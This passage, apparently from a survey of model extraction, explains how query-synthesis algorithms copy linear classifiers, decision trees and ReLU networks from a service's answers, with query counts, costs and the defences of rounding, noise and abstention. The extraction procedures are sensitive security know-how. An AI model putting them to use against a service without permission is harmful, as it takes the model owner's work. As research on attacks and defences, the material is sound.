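A learner can't choose its queries by listing every surviving hypothesis in a class of realistic size. Linear classifiers and small decision trees have enough structure that learning theorists have found algorithms to compute each query directly, without the list. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any such algorithm is also an extraction procedure with the same query complexity.

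The algorithm's assumptions must also hold for the server. The copier must know the hypothesis class, and the target must belong to it. The server must accept every input the algorithm makes up and answer it correctly. The copy is close to the target only in the sense the algorithm guarantees. For linear classifiers this usually means a small geometric error, and for trees over yes/no features it means agreement on most possible feature combinations.

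The algorithm must also work from queries alone, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that some query-synthesis algorithms need a few labelled examples to start. For a linear classifier through the origin, one query provides an example of each class, because x and −x lie on opposite sides of the boundary. But for a fraud detector that flags one input in a million, finding the first flagged input could take more queries than the rest of the extraction.

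### Line search

In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how a spammer might probe a linear filter, which blocks a message when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through. The straight line between them crosses the filter's boundary once, so twenty steps of binary search locate the crossing to within a millionth of the line's length.

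Starting from a point on the boundary, the learner can use further searches to measure the weights one at a time. Suppose feature 1 has weight 2 and feature 2 has weight 3. Raising feature 2 by one unit adds 3 to the sum. The learner searches for the change in feature 1 that brings the input back to the boundary and finds −1.5, so the second weight is 1.5 times the first. Repeating this for every other feature gives all the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the classification.

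The number of queries is of order d log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector. If a is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, log₂(1/(aε)) is about 23, while log₂(1/ε) is about 13. The bound grows without limit as any weight approaches zero. Later algorithms avoid this by searching for the direction of the weight vector instead of measuring individual weights.

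### A linear classifier in the plane

In two dimensions, a linear classifier through the origin has one unknown, the direction of its unit normal vector w. Suppose w points at 60°. The oracle returns +1 if the query x makes an angle of less than 90° with w and −1 if the angle is larger, regardless of the length of x.

The first query can point in any direction, and its answer rules out half the circle. Each later query points perpendicular to the middle of the remaining arc, so either answer eliminates half of that arc.

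| Query | Direction of x | Answer | Remaining directions for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | +1 | −90° to 90° |
| 2 | 90° | +1 | 0° to 90° |
| 3 | 135° | +1 | 45° to 90° |
| 4 | 157.5° | −1 | 45° to 67.5° |
| 5 | 146.25° | +1 | 56.25° to 67.5° |
| 6 | 151.875° | −1 | 56.25° to 61.875° |

The middle of the last arc is 59.1°, less than a degree from the true angle. After m queries the arc is 2π/2ᵐ radians wide, so its middle is at most π/2ᵐ from w. Reaching a geometric error of ε therefore takes log₂(π/ε) queries, rounded up, which is 15 for ε = 0.0001. The queries also move toward the target's boundary, which is at 150° in this example. The sixth query is less than two degrees from it.

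### From two dimensions to many

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* extends this search to d dimensions with a method called dimension coupling. For example, to find the weights w = (3/13, 4/13, 12/13), the learner first sends only queries whose third coordinate is zero. The answers depend only on the first two weights, so the planar search finds their direction, (0.6, 0.8).

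The learner then treats u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as a single axis and searches the plane that contains u and the third axis. In this plane, w has coordinates 5/13 along u and 12/13 along the third axis, so its three weights are 3/13, 4/13 and 12/13. Each search merges two axes into one, so d dimensions take d − 1 searches.

Every search after the first may work with an axis that is slightly off. The paper proves that if each search is accurate to within η, the final error is at most 5η(d − 1). To reach a final error of ε, each search must therefore aim for ε/(5(d − 1)), which takes

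(d − 1) × log₂(5π(d − 1)/ε)

queries in total, with the logarithm rounded up. For 64 dimensions and ε = 0.0001, this is 63 × 24 = 1,512. The paper gives the total as of order d log(1/ε), which leaves out the extra precision that each search needs in higher dimensions. With 64 dimensions, this accounts for about eight of the 24 queries in each search.

### Halving an ellipsoid

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, search all d dimensions at once. Each answer places w on one side of a plane through the origin, so the version space is a patch on the unit sphere. The ideal query would halve this patch's area, but finding such a query in high dimensions is often too complex to be practical. They replace the patch with the largest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) consistent with every answer and with its centre μ on the sphere. Finding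 this ellipsoid is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve quickly.

Any query x perpendicular to the ellipsoid's centre μ cuts the ellipsoid exactly in half. For every point v in the ellipsoid, the opposite point 2μ − v is also in it. Because x·μ = 0, x·v and x·(2μ − v) have opposite signs, so the answer to the query rules out exactly one of the two points.

In high dimensions, many directions are perpendicular to μ, and the algorithm chooses the one in which the ellipsoid is longest. Choosing one at random works badly because repeated cuts across the short axes can flatten the ellipsoid into a thin sheet. The sheet's volume is tiny, but two points at opposite ends of it still differ a lot.

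In experiments with random targets in 25, 50 and 75 dimensions, the geometric error after m queries was about e^(−m/2d), so reaching ε took about 2d ln(1/ε) queries. The paper fits this formula to its measurements but doesn't prove it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also report that in 25 dimensions their algorithm reached an error of 0.0001 with less than 3% of the queries needed by uncertainty sampling, which here means querying random directions perpendicular to the current estimate of w. By their formula, their algorithm needs about 460 queries to reach that error, so uncertainty sampling would need more than 15,000. The runs stopped at 1,000 queries, so the comparison appears to rely on extrapolation.

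### Measured queries and the fewest possible

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran the ellipsoid algorithm against linear classifiers they had trained on four small public datasets. The largest classifier had 64 inputs, the pixels of small images of handwritten digits. Using only hard labels, the algorithm copied it to within a geometric error of 0.0001 after 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices.

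The covering argument gives a lower bound on the number of queries any learner needs. On the unit sphere in 64 dimensions, the vectors within 0.0001 of a given output form a small cap. The cap is almost flat, so its area is close to the volume of a 63-dimensional ball of radius 0.0001. This is about 0.0001⁶³/20 of the sphere's area, so covering the sphere takes at least 20 × 10²⁵² outputs. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 841.4, so the learner needs at least 842 yes/no answers.

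The prices marked on a plot in the paper give the counts for two larger errors as well.

| Geometric error | Covering bound | Ellipsoid algorithm, measured | 2d ln(1/ε) | Dimension coupling, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 423 | 470 | 590 | 1,071 |
| 0.001 | 633 | 700 | 884 | 1,260 |
| 0.0001 | 842 | 900 | 1,179 | 1,512 |

The measured counts are only 7% to 11% above the covering bound, so no other algorithm could save much on a typical target of this kind. They are also well below what the 2015 formula gives, possibly because a trained classifier's weights are more regular than the random directions used in 2015. However, the counts come from a single dataset, and the covering bound allows a particular target to be easier than most.

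Chandrasekaran and colleagues ended each run when the copy came within ε of the true w, which a real copier wouldn't know. Stopping at the right moment can lower the covering bound by at most one query, because a learner that may stop at any point up to T queries has fewer than 2ᵀ⁺¹ possible outputs. They also tried a stopping rule that a real copier could use, based on how stable the copy was over its most recent steps, and found similar errors and query counts.

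The bound grows in proportion to the number of weights. A linear classifier for 224-by-224-pixel colour images has 150,528 weights, so copying it to the same geometric error would take at least two million yes/no answers.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran Lowd and Meek's line search and, at an error of 0.01, divided its query counts by those of dimension coupling. The last column here is calculated from these ratios.

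| Dataset | Features | Line-search queries | Geometric error reached | Dimension-coupling queries for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 189 | 0.071 | 113 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 940 | 0.162 | 295 |
| Digits | 64 | 1,879 | 0.665 | 717 |

Line search used more queries on every dataset and still produced a worse copy. An error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of about 39°, so on inputs spread evenly in all directions the copy would disagree with the target 22% of the time. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to find small changes that would get a message past a filter, not to minimize geometric error.

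It is less clear which of the newer algorithms is better. On the digits, dimension coupling needed about 717 queries to reach an error of 0.01, while the ellipsoid algorithm needed about 470. In the noiseless experiments of *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, dimension coupling had the lower error for the same number of queries. It also ran about a thousand times faster because it doesn't solve an optimization problem before each query.

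### Decision trees as sums of parities

In 1993 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published an algorithm for copying decision trees that take n yes/no features and answer +1 or −1. It treats the tree as a weighted sum of parities. The parity of a set of features is +1 if an even number of them are yes, and −1 if an odd number are. Every function with these inputs and outputs equals exactly one weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities, and the squares of the weights add up to 1.

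Take a tree that returns −1 when features 1 and 2 are both 1, and +1 otherwise. Its sum is

f = ½ + ½χ₁ + ½χ₂ − ½χ₁₂,

where χ₁ and χ₂ are the parities of the single features, χ₁₂ is the parity of the pair, and the constant belongs to the empty set. When both features are 1, this gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1. Features that the tree ignores add no terms. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 parities, and only these four have a nonzero weight.

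For a tree with m leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most m. Weights smaller than ε/m therefore contribute at most ε to the sum of squares, and at most m²/ε weights are larger than ε/m. The learner only has to find these large weights. Its copy adds up the corresponding terms and returns the sign of the sum.

It finds them by elimination. The learner divides the parities into those that include feature 1 and those that don't, and estimates the sum of squared weights in each group. It drops any group whose total is near zero, splits the others by feature 2, and continues through the remaining features. In the example, the first two splits leave four groups with a total of ¼ each. Each later split produces eight groups, four with a total of ¼ and four with zero. With 20 features, the learner tests 2 + 4 + 18 × 8 = 150 groups instead of a million parities.

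After k splits, the parities in a group all include the same features from among the first k. To estimate the group's total, the learner synthesizes pairs of random inputs that agree on every feature after the k-th, with the first k features chosen independently for each input. For each pair, it multiplies the model's two answers together, then multiplies the result by the parity of the group's shared features in each input. The average of this product over many pairs estimates the group's total. The learner has to synthesize these queries because two random examples almost never agree on a long run of features.

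The number of queries is polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), but it can still be large. By a standard bound on sampling error, distinguishing a total of ¼ from zero in all 150 groups with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 pairs per group. That is roughly 330,000 queries, almost a third of all possible inputs. The method becomes worthwhile with more features. At 40 features, the same calculation gives about 750,000 queries out of about a trillion possible inputs.

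Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) note in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that, with high probability, the algorithm recovers a tree exactly if its depth is logarithmic in n. In a tree of depth k every weight is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, so rounding sufficiently precise estimates gives the true values. If k is log₂ n, the multiples are 1/n apart and the number of queries stays polynomial. The trees that needed 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case were deeper, with depth n.

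The guarantee's main weakness in practice is that it treats all 2ⁿ feature combinations as equally likely. Suppose a service encodes age as ten yes/no features, one for each age band, so that exactly one of them is 1 for any customer. Only ten of the 1,024 combinations can then occur, and a copy that errs on less than 1% of all combinations could be wrong about every real customer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues encoded their features this way. They cited Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm to show that extraction is possible, but used a different method in their tree experiments.

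### Experiments with curved boundaries and trees

A kernel support vector machine, or kernel SVM, can have a curved boundary. It scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples and returns the sign of the score. This is equivalent to applying a linear classifier after transforming the input into a space with many more dimensions, often infinitely many. When the number of dimensions is finite, a halfspace algorithm could compute a good query in that space, but there may be no input that maps to that query.

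Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore used random inputs. They queried a few to train a first copy. At each later step, they generated a batch of random inputs, computed the copy's score for each, and queried only the input whose score was closest to zero. They compared this with adaptive retraining, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. Adaptive retraining finds inputs near the target's boundary by line search and uses a query at every step of the search, whereas scoring inputs on the copy uses no queries.

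| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Choosing by the copy's score: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The new method used between 5 and 227 times fewer queries, but its copies were less accurate on three of the four datasets. On Mushroom, the error rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. Adaptive retraining might have reached 5.5% error with far fewer than 11,301 queries, so the ratios probably overstate the savings at equal accuracy.

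On Adult, the new method did better on both counts and used only 48 queries. Adult contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the same researchers' decision tree was right 81.2% of the time on it. The 98.2% is therefore probably fidelity rather than accuracy. If the target gives the same answer for most people, a copy can have high fidelity without learning much about the boundary. The paper doesn't report how often the target gave each answer.

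For decision trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used importance-weighted active learning. The learner draws random inputs and queries each one with a certain probability. To set that probability, it compares the best tree so far with the best alternative that would give the input a different label. It always queries the input if the two trees fit the earlier answers about equally well, and usually skips it if the alternative fits much worse. A queried input that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen counts ten times in later training, which corrects for the skipped inputs.

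The comparison is with path finding, another method by Tramèr and colleagues. It gets more information from the server, which accepts incomplete inputs and identifies the leaf that each one reaches.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Path-finding queries | Label-only queries | Label-only copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| Steak | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |
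| Iris | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey | 79% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |

On Adult and the happiness survey, the label-only method needed more than 13 times as many queries. For Adult, which has 48,842 records, the learner sent about five queries per record. The selection rule partly explains these high counts. With the constants that the method's inventors used for trees, even after 10,000 inputs the learner still queries every input for which the alternative tree's error is less than about nine percentage points higher. Changing one leaf of a tree often affects a smaller share of inputs than that.

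The accuracies in this table are measured against the correct answers, so they are a poor measure of fidelity. On Steak, the copy was 21 percentage points more accurate than the target. If both figures come from the same test inputs, the copy must have disagreed with the target on at least 21% of them. On Adult, the two accuracies are compatible with any fidelity between 61.4% and 99%.

Both methods choose among random inputs, whereas the halfspace algorithms try to compute an optimal query. The theory behind them is also weaker. The proof for importance-weighted active learning makes assumptions about where the inputs come from, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues used uniformly random ones. Their results show how the methods performed on a few datasets, but they give no lower bound close enough to show how many of those queries were necessary.

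### Baum and Lang's human labellers

Learning from synthesized inputs ran into trouble in the early 1990s because people had to answer the queries. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, had success when the answers were computed instead. They cite a proof by Baum that, for neural networks with up to four hidden units, queries make it possible to fit the examples in polynomial time. They also tested much larger, randomly generated networks. On some of these, ordinary training without queries got stuck after 150 hours of computing, with only 90% of the training examples right.

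In 1992 they then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people as the oracle. According to Angluin and colleagues, a typical query was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and the labellers gave very inconsistent answers. Psychologists have also found in other settings that the same person is rarely consistent about exactly where a concept ends. This is a serious problem for query synthesis because binary search keeps moving toward the boundary, where people are least reliable.

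A deployed classifier will label a blurred image, and a deterministic one will return the same label every time, which removes Baum and Lang's obstacle. The label also does not have to be correct, because someone copying the model is trying to find the target's boundary, wherever it is.

In a linear classifier the same weights apply to every input, so an answer about a meaningless blur also constrains the answers on real digits. More flexible models may treat blurs in ways that have little to do with how they classify digits. In the clothing-image experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, for example, the copies agreed with the target far less often on random noise than on ordinary images. Using more queries to improve that agreement on noise could leave a copy's fidelity on clothes almost unchanged.

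Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries can't reduce the number of examples needed for a guarantee that holds under an unknown input distribution. This is because the answers to constructed queries don't show the learner how the inputs are distributed, as random examples do.

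## How the form and reliability of answers change the number of queries

Copying the 64-feature digit classifier to within 0.0001 took 900 queries because each answer was a single yes or no. If the server had also returned the number it used to decide each answer, 65 queries would have produced an exact copy.

### Solving for the weights

Each real-valued answer gives one equation for the weights, so d + 1 queries can recover a linear function of d inputs, as in the earlier example with three coefficients. The learner must choose the queries so that no equation follows from the others. With two inputs, for example, three points on one straight line aren't enough, because the answers at two of them determine the answer at the third.

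The method also works on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum a(x) into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x))). The learner recovers a(x) by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). For instance, a reported probability of 0.88 means a(x) is about 2. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recount that Florian Tramèr and colleagues used confidence scores in 2016 to copy logistic regression models with d + 1 queries. With hard labels, the number of queries is of order d log(1/ε), which grows as the learner demands more precision.

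The covering bound of about 842 bits for the digit classifier still holds, because 65 answers in the standard 64-bit number format can carry up to 4,160 bits.

### What rounding takes away

Rounding a probability to two decimal places leaves 101 possible answers, from 0.00 to 1.00. Each answer carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and the covering bound for the digit classifier becomes 127 queries. With four decimal places, each answer carries at most 13.3 bits and the bound falls to 64, which is about the number of queries that equation solving uses.

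Most rounded answers carry less than the maximum information, because probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. A reported 0.50 places a(x) within 0.02 of zero, while a reported 0.99 places it only between 4.2 and 5.3. The learner therefore gets the most precise equations from inputs near the decision boundary, but it has to find those inputs first.

Rounding protects a linear regression much less, because its outputs have no upper limit. If the service rounds to two decimals, the queries (0, 0) and (1, 0) give the first weight to within 0.01. Replacing (1, 0) with (1000, 0) gives a thousand times the weight to within 0.01, so the weight itself is known to within 0.00001. To prevent this, the service would have to limit the size of the inputs it accepts.

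Rounding scores doesn't affect customers who only want a decision, but it can create ties for those who rank cases by score. If the service still returns the label, rounding can't make the model harder to copy than returning the label alone would.

### Gradients and the signs of derivatives

Some services explain a prediction by reporting its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one query reveals all d of them.

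In a network with one layer of rectified linear units, the gradient is the sum of contributions from the neurons that are switched on. Suppose one neuron contributes 3 × max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) to the output. It adds nothing to the gradient while it is off and (3, 6) while it is on. A learner that has found the switching point by line search can subtract the gradients on either side of it to get the neuron's incoming weights, 1 and 2, up to a common factor. This comparison takes two gradient queries, even with a thousand inputs.

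For two-layer networks, the number of queries can depend on the number of neurons but not on the number of inputs. Smitha Milli and colleagues published this result in 2019, and Gaikwad (2026) cites it in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*.

Even the sign of a derivative, a single bit, can save many queries. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that return the sign of a polynomial p(x) of degree d. With labels alone, the learner again faces the problem of finding a single short interval, even at degree two. The paper therefore lets the learner ask for the signs of the derivatives too. In a medical setting, this is like asking a doctor whether a patient is getting better as well as whether the patient is ill.

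Suppose p is positive only between 0.369 and 0.371. It rises to the left of 0.37 and falls to the right, so the learner can find the peak by binary search, using the sign of the first derivative. Two more binary searches find the ends of the interval. For higher degrees, the learner starts with the (d − 1)th derivative, which is a straight line and changes sign at most once. Between the sign changes of one derivative, the next lower derivative only rises or only falls, so binary search works on it too.

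The algorithm needs about d³ log(1/εδ) queries, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, and any algorithm needs on the order of d log(1/ε). But if any one of the derivatives is unavailable, the worst case returns to the order of 1/ε. With two input variables, the worst case is on the order of 1/ε even when the learner gets the signs of all first and second derivatives. However, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that labels alone are usually enough when the polynomial's roots and the learner's sample are spread uniformly at random, because very short intervals are then rare.

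A service that returned p(x) itself would make all this unnecessary, since d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree d.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the model's decision to be different. For a rejected loan application, it might be the nearest set of figures that the model would have accepted. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such explanation can be enough to recover a linear classifier's boundary.

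If the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and the query is (3, 0), the counterfactual is the nearest point on the boundary in straight-line distance, (1.8, 0.6). The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the shift of (−1.2, 0.6) reveals the direction of the weights, (2, −1). Putting the counterfactual into 2x₁ − x₂ then gives the constant, 3. One ordinary label shows which class is on each side.

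This works in any number of dimensions. For the linear image classifier with 150,528 weights, one counterfactual would replace at least two million yes/no answers. However, that counterfactual would consist of 150,528 numbers, which a count of queries does not reflect.

The result depends on how the service measures distance. Otto and colleagues show that one counterfactual suffices for every distance based on a differentiable norm, meaning a measure of length without sharp corners. The norm that measures the largest change to any single feature isn't differentiable. If the service uses it, the nearest counterfactual to (3, 0) is (2, 1), but the boundary 5x₁ − x₂ = 9 would produce the same answer, so the learner still doesn't know the weights.

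The attacker knows a point on the boundary, and d independent points determine the boundary in d dimensions. In the example, a second query at (−1, 1) returns (1, −1), and the line through (2, 1) and (1, −1) is the true boundary. The general procedure takes d + 1 counterfactuals, provided its first query doesn't lie on the boundary.

Another non-differentiable distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all features. Under this distance, there is always a nearest counterfactual that changes only the feature with the largest weight. A counterfactual such as "raise your income by this much" is easier to act on than small changes to twenty features, and it reveals less about the model.

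Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which must remain valid after any change up to a fixed size. These lie beyond the boundary, so the learner has to correct for the gap. If it knows the size of the gap, it needs one robust counterfactual and one label under a differentiable norm, or d + 1 of each otherwise. Robustness therefore at most doubles the number of queries, but it also means applicants are told to make a bigger change than the decision required.

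These proofs assume that every feature can take any real value and that the counterfactual is exactly the nearest one. Real services often use heuristics that return a nearby point rather than the nearest one, and some features, such as a person's age, can't be changed at will. Otto and colleagues leave both cases as open questions.

For decision trees, Otto and colleagues credit *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, with exact reconstruction from counterfactuals and a guarantee on the number of queries. Each leaf of a tree with numerical features covers a box. The point in a box nearest to the query by straight-line distance differs from the query only in the features whose values fall outside the box. Each of those features moves exactly to the edge of the box, which is one of the tree's thresholds. A counterfactual at that point therefore reveals thresholds that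 would take a binary search to find with hard labels. This works only if the counterfactual lands on the threshold, not beyond it. Each counterfactual also describes only one part of the tree, so a large tree still takes many queries.

Gaikwad tested copying models with both labels and counterfactuals on seven classification tasks and reports that, in the best case, this took 200 times fewer queries than a published method that uses labels alone.

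### Labels flipped at random

A service could also try to protect its model by giving some wrong answers. Suppose it flips each yes/no label with probability ρ < 1/2, independently for each query, including repeats. The learner can send the same input r times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8).

If the noise-free algorithm sends q queries, all q majorities must be right. Choosing r so that each fails with probability at most δ/q keeps the chance of any failure below δ. The total number of queries is then

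q × 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ).

The confidence falls from 1 − δ to 1 − 2δ, because the original algorithm may also fail.

For ρ = 0.4, the factor 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 200. With q = 900 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9.8, so the learner repeats each query 1,960 times and sends 1,764,000 queries in all. At Amazon's 2019 price, these would cost $176, compared with nine cents for 900 queries without repetition.

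At the same noise level, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied the digit classifier to within 0.0001 using a noise-tolerant version of dimension coupling. This took 36,546 queries ($3.65), far fewer than voting would need. The comparison is inexact because the 900 noise-free queries behind the voting total came from the ellipsoid algorithm. Starting from dimension coupling's guaranteed 1,512 would raise that total to about 3.1 million. Part of voting's higher count comes from a loose inequality in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard one, cuts the repeats from 1,960 to 490, but the resulting total of 441,000 is still twelve times the measured count.

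Most of the remaining wasted queries go to making each answer almost certain before asking the next question. A noise-tolerant binary search can instead keep a probability for every possible position of a threshold. Suppose all positions between 0 and 1 start equally likely and the first answer places the threshold in the left half. With ρ = 0.4, the left half then has probability 0.6 and the right half 0.4. The search next queries the point with equal probability on both sides, about 0.417. A wrong answer shifts some probability in the wrong direction, but later answers can shift it back.

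Information theory shows how close this comes to the limit. A label flipped with probability ρ carries at most

1 + ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. Dividing the 842 bits for the digit classifier by this amount gives a rough minimum for any learner.

| Share of labels flipped | Most bits per label | Rough minimum number of queries | Majority-vote guarantee from 900 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
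| 0 | 1 | 842 | no repeats needed |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1,600 | 110,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3,000 | 196,200 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 29,000 | 1,764,000 |

The measured 36,546 queries are only about a quarter above the minimum, so there was little left to save.

Random flipping harms honest customers far more than it hinders a copier. At ρ = 0.4, the accuracy of a classifier that was right 95% of the time falls to 59%. Customers could also repeat each query and take the most common answer, but they would have to pay for every repeat.

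Voting works only if the server randomizes its answer independently each time a query is repeated. If the server stores its first answer and returns it again, the learner gets no new information. For a linear classifier through the origin, the learner can instead query x, 2x and 3x, which all have the same true label. If the server treats these as different inputs, their errors are independent again. The majority-vote result also applies only to labels, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no straightforward extension to real-valued outputs.

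### Noise near the boundary

In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence that makes answers noisy near the decision boundary, where a copier is most likely to query. The server learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. Nearly all of these classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, but they split almost evenly on inputs close to it.

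Suppose that each weight varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the inputs have length 1. At a distance of 0.3 from the average boundary, the server gives the wrong label about 0.1% of the time. At 0.01 it is wrong 46% of the time, and at 0.001, 49.6%. By the formula above, a reliable majority at a distance of 0.001 takes more than a million repeats of a single query.

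The later queries of a binary search get the least reliable answers, as with Baum and Lang's human labellers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the error rate on the inputs that dimension coupling produced and found an average close to one half, sometimes slightly above it. Where the rate is above one half, repeating a query more times only makes the learner more confident in the wrong label. Neither majority voting nor dimension coupling could recover the classifier.

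Random queries can approximate the weight vector of a linear classifier even when some of its labels are wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the unit sphere, multiplied each one by its label (+1 or −1), and averaged the results. In directions parallel to the boundary, the contributions cancel out on average because the inputs and the noise are both symmetric. They don't cancel in the direction of the true weights, because labels are right more often than wrong, so the average points roughly along the weight vector. If the average is too short, the noise was stronger than assumed.

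When labels are noisy, the number of random queries needed to reach an error of ε grows as d/ε², and faster in d when the noise is strong. Each additional decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many queries. In the experiments, an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, but 0.001 took about ten million, or $1,000 at Amazon's price. With reliable labels, the ellipsoid algorithm reached 0.001 on the digits in 700 queries. The random queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the learner can send them all in parallel.

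The method relies on the symmetry of this defence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that simple averaging does not work when the error rate can vary arbitrarily between inputs, even if it always stays below one half. Their result therefore defeats one published defence for linear classifiers, but it doesn't show that every kind of input-dependent noise fails as a defence.

The randomized classifier harms honest customers much less than uniform flipping does. Its inventors found no notable loss of accuracy. But customers near the decision boundary may get different answers to the same question, which would be hard to justify to someone refused a loan.

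### Declining to answer

A service may also withhold answers. In *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, Yan and Zhang (2024) analyse a labeller who is paid per label and wants the learner to need as many labels as possible. The labeller may abstain but not lie, and earns nothing unless the learner can eventually identify the target. They prove that for some classes over a set X of inputs, abstention raises the number of queries from the order of log |X| to the order of |X|.

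A variation on the password problem shows how this can happen. Suppose that, besides the N possible passwords, there are log₂ N extra inputs whose labels give the password's position in binary. If the labeller answers every query, the learner needs only the extra inputs, 20 of them for a 20-bit password. A labeller who abstains on those inputs forces the learner to search through the million or so possible passwords, and still gets paid because the target remains identifiable.

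Abstaining can also backfire. *The Human-AI Substitution Game* gives an example with five hypotheses and three inputs.

| Hypothesis | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + |
| B | − | − | + |
| C | + | + | − |
| D | − | + | − |
| E | + | + | + |

If the labeller abstains on input 1, no other input can separate A from B or C from D. Since the labeller must leave the target identifiable, the target must be E, and the learner has found it without receiving a label. Yan and Zhang's algorithm removes such indistinguishable hypotheses before choosing the query that splits the rest most evenly. It needs at most about ln |F| times the minimum possible number of labels.

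A company protecting a model has no duty to leave it identifiable, so a copier can't make the same deduction. But declining a query can still reveal where the boundary is. Gaikwad compares two rules for a service that may decline, say, 30% of its normal traffic. One declines queries at random, and the other declines those closest to the boundary.

Random abstention carries no information, so the learner needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many queries. Customers suffer at least as much, since 30% of them get no answer. Abstaining near the boundary can make copying much easier. The earlier interval of width 0.002 might take more than five hundred queries to find from labels alone. If the service declines every query within 0.149 of the interval's ends, the region without answers is 0.3 wide, so one of the queries 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 must hit it. Two binary searches then find the region's edges,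 and a learner that knows the rule moves each edge inward by 0.149 to get the ends of the interval. This takes about twenty queries in all.

For a class of VC dimension d, Gaikwad gives a rate of order d log(1/ε) queries when the service abstains near the boundary and the class meets a regularity condition. When the service abstains at random, the worst-case rate is of order d/ε. The difference disappears where labels alone already allow an efficient search, as they do for linear classifiers on Gaussian and similar inputs.

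Yet abstaining near the boundary protects better against someone who already knows the model and wants a barely acceptable input approved, such as a fraudster adjusting a transaction. It blocks all such attempts, while random abstention lets 70% through. It also leaves only borderline customers without an answer, and a bank might want to send those cases to a human reviewer anyway.

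## Recovering neural networks from queries

When the answers are exact numbers, d + 1 queries determine a linear function of d inputs. A neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) consists of linear pieces, so a learner can recover each piece the same way. The learner can then work out the weights of individual neurons from the places where two pieces meet.

### How a change of slope reveals a neuron

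Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x − 1) + 3 max(0, 4 − x).

The first neuron is on when x is above 1, and the second when x is below 4. As long as neither neuron switches, f is a straight line.

| Range of x | Neurons that are on | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | second | 12 − 3x | −3 |
| 1 to 4 | both | 10 − x | −1 |
| above 4 | first | 2x − 2 | 2 |

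The slope rises by 2 at x = 1 and by 3 at x = 4. Each of these kinks is the point where one neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope equals the neuron's outgoing weight times the absolute value of its incoming weight.

The missing sign determines whether the neuron is active to the left or right of its bend. The functions max(0, x − 4) and max(0, 4 − x) bend at the same point and by the same amount, but the first is active to the right of 4 and the second to the left. In this example, the slope at the far left is enough to determine the signs, because only neurons that are active to the left of their bends contribute to it. That slope is −3, so the neuron at 4 is active to the left of 4 and the neuron at 1 is active to the right of 1.

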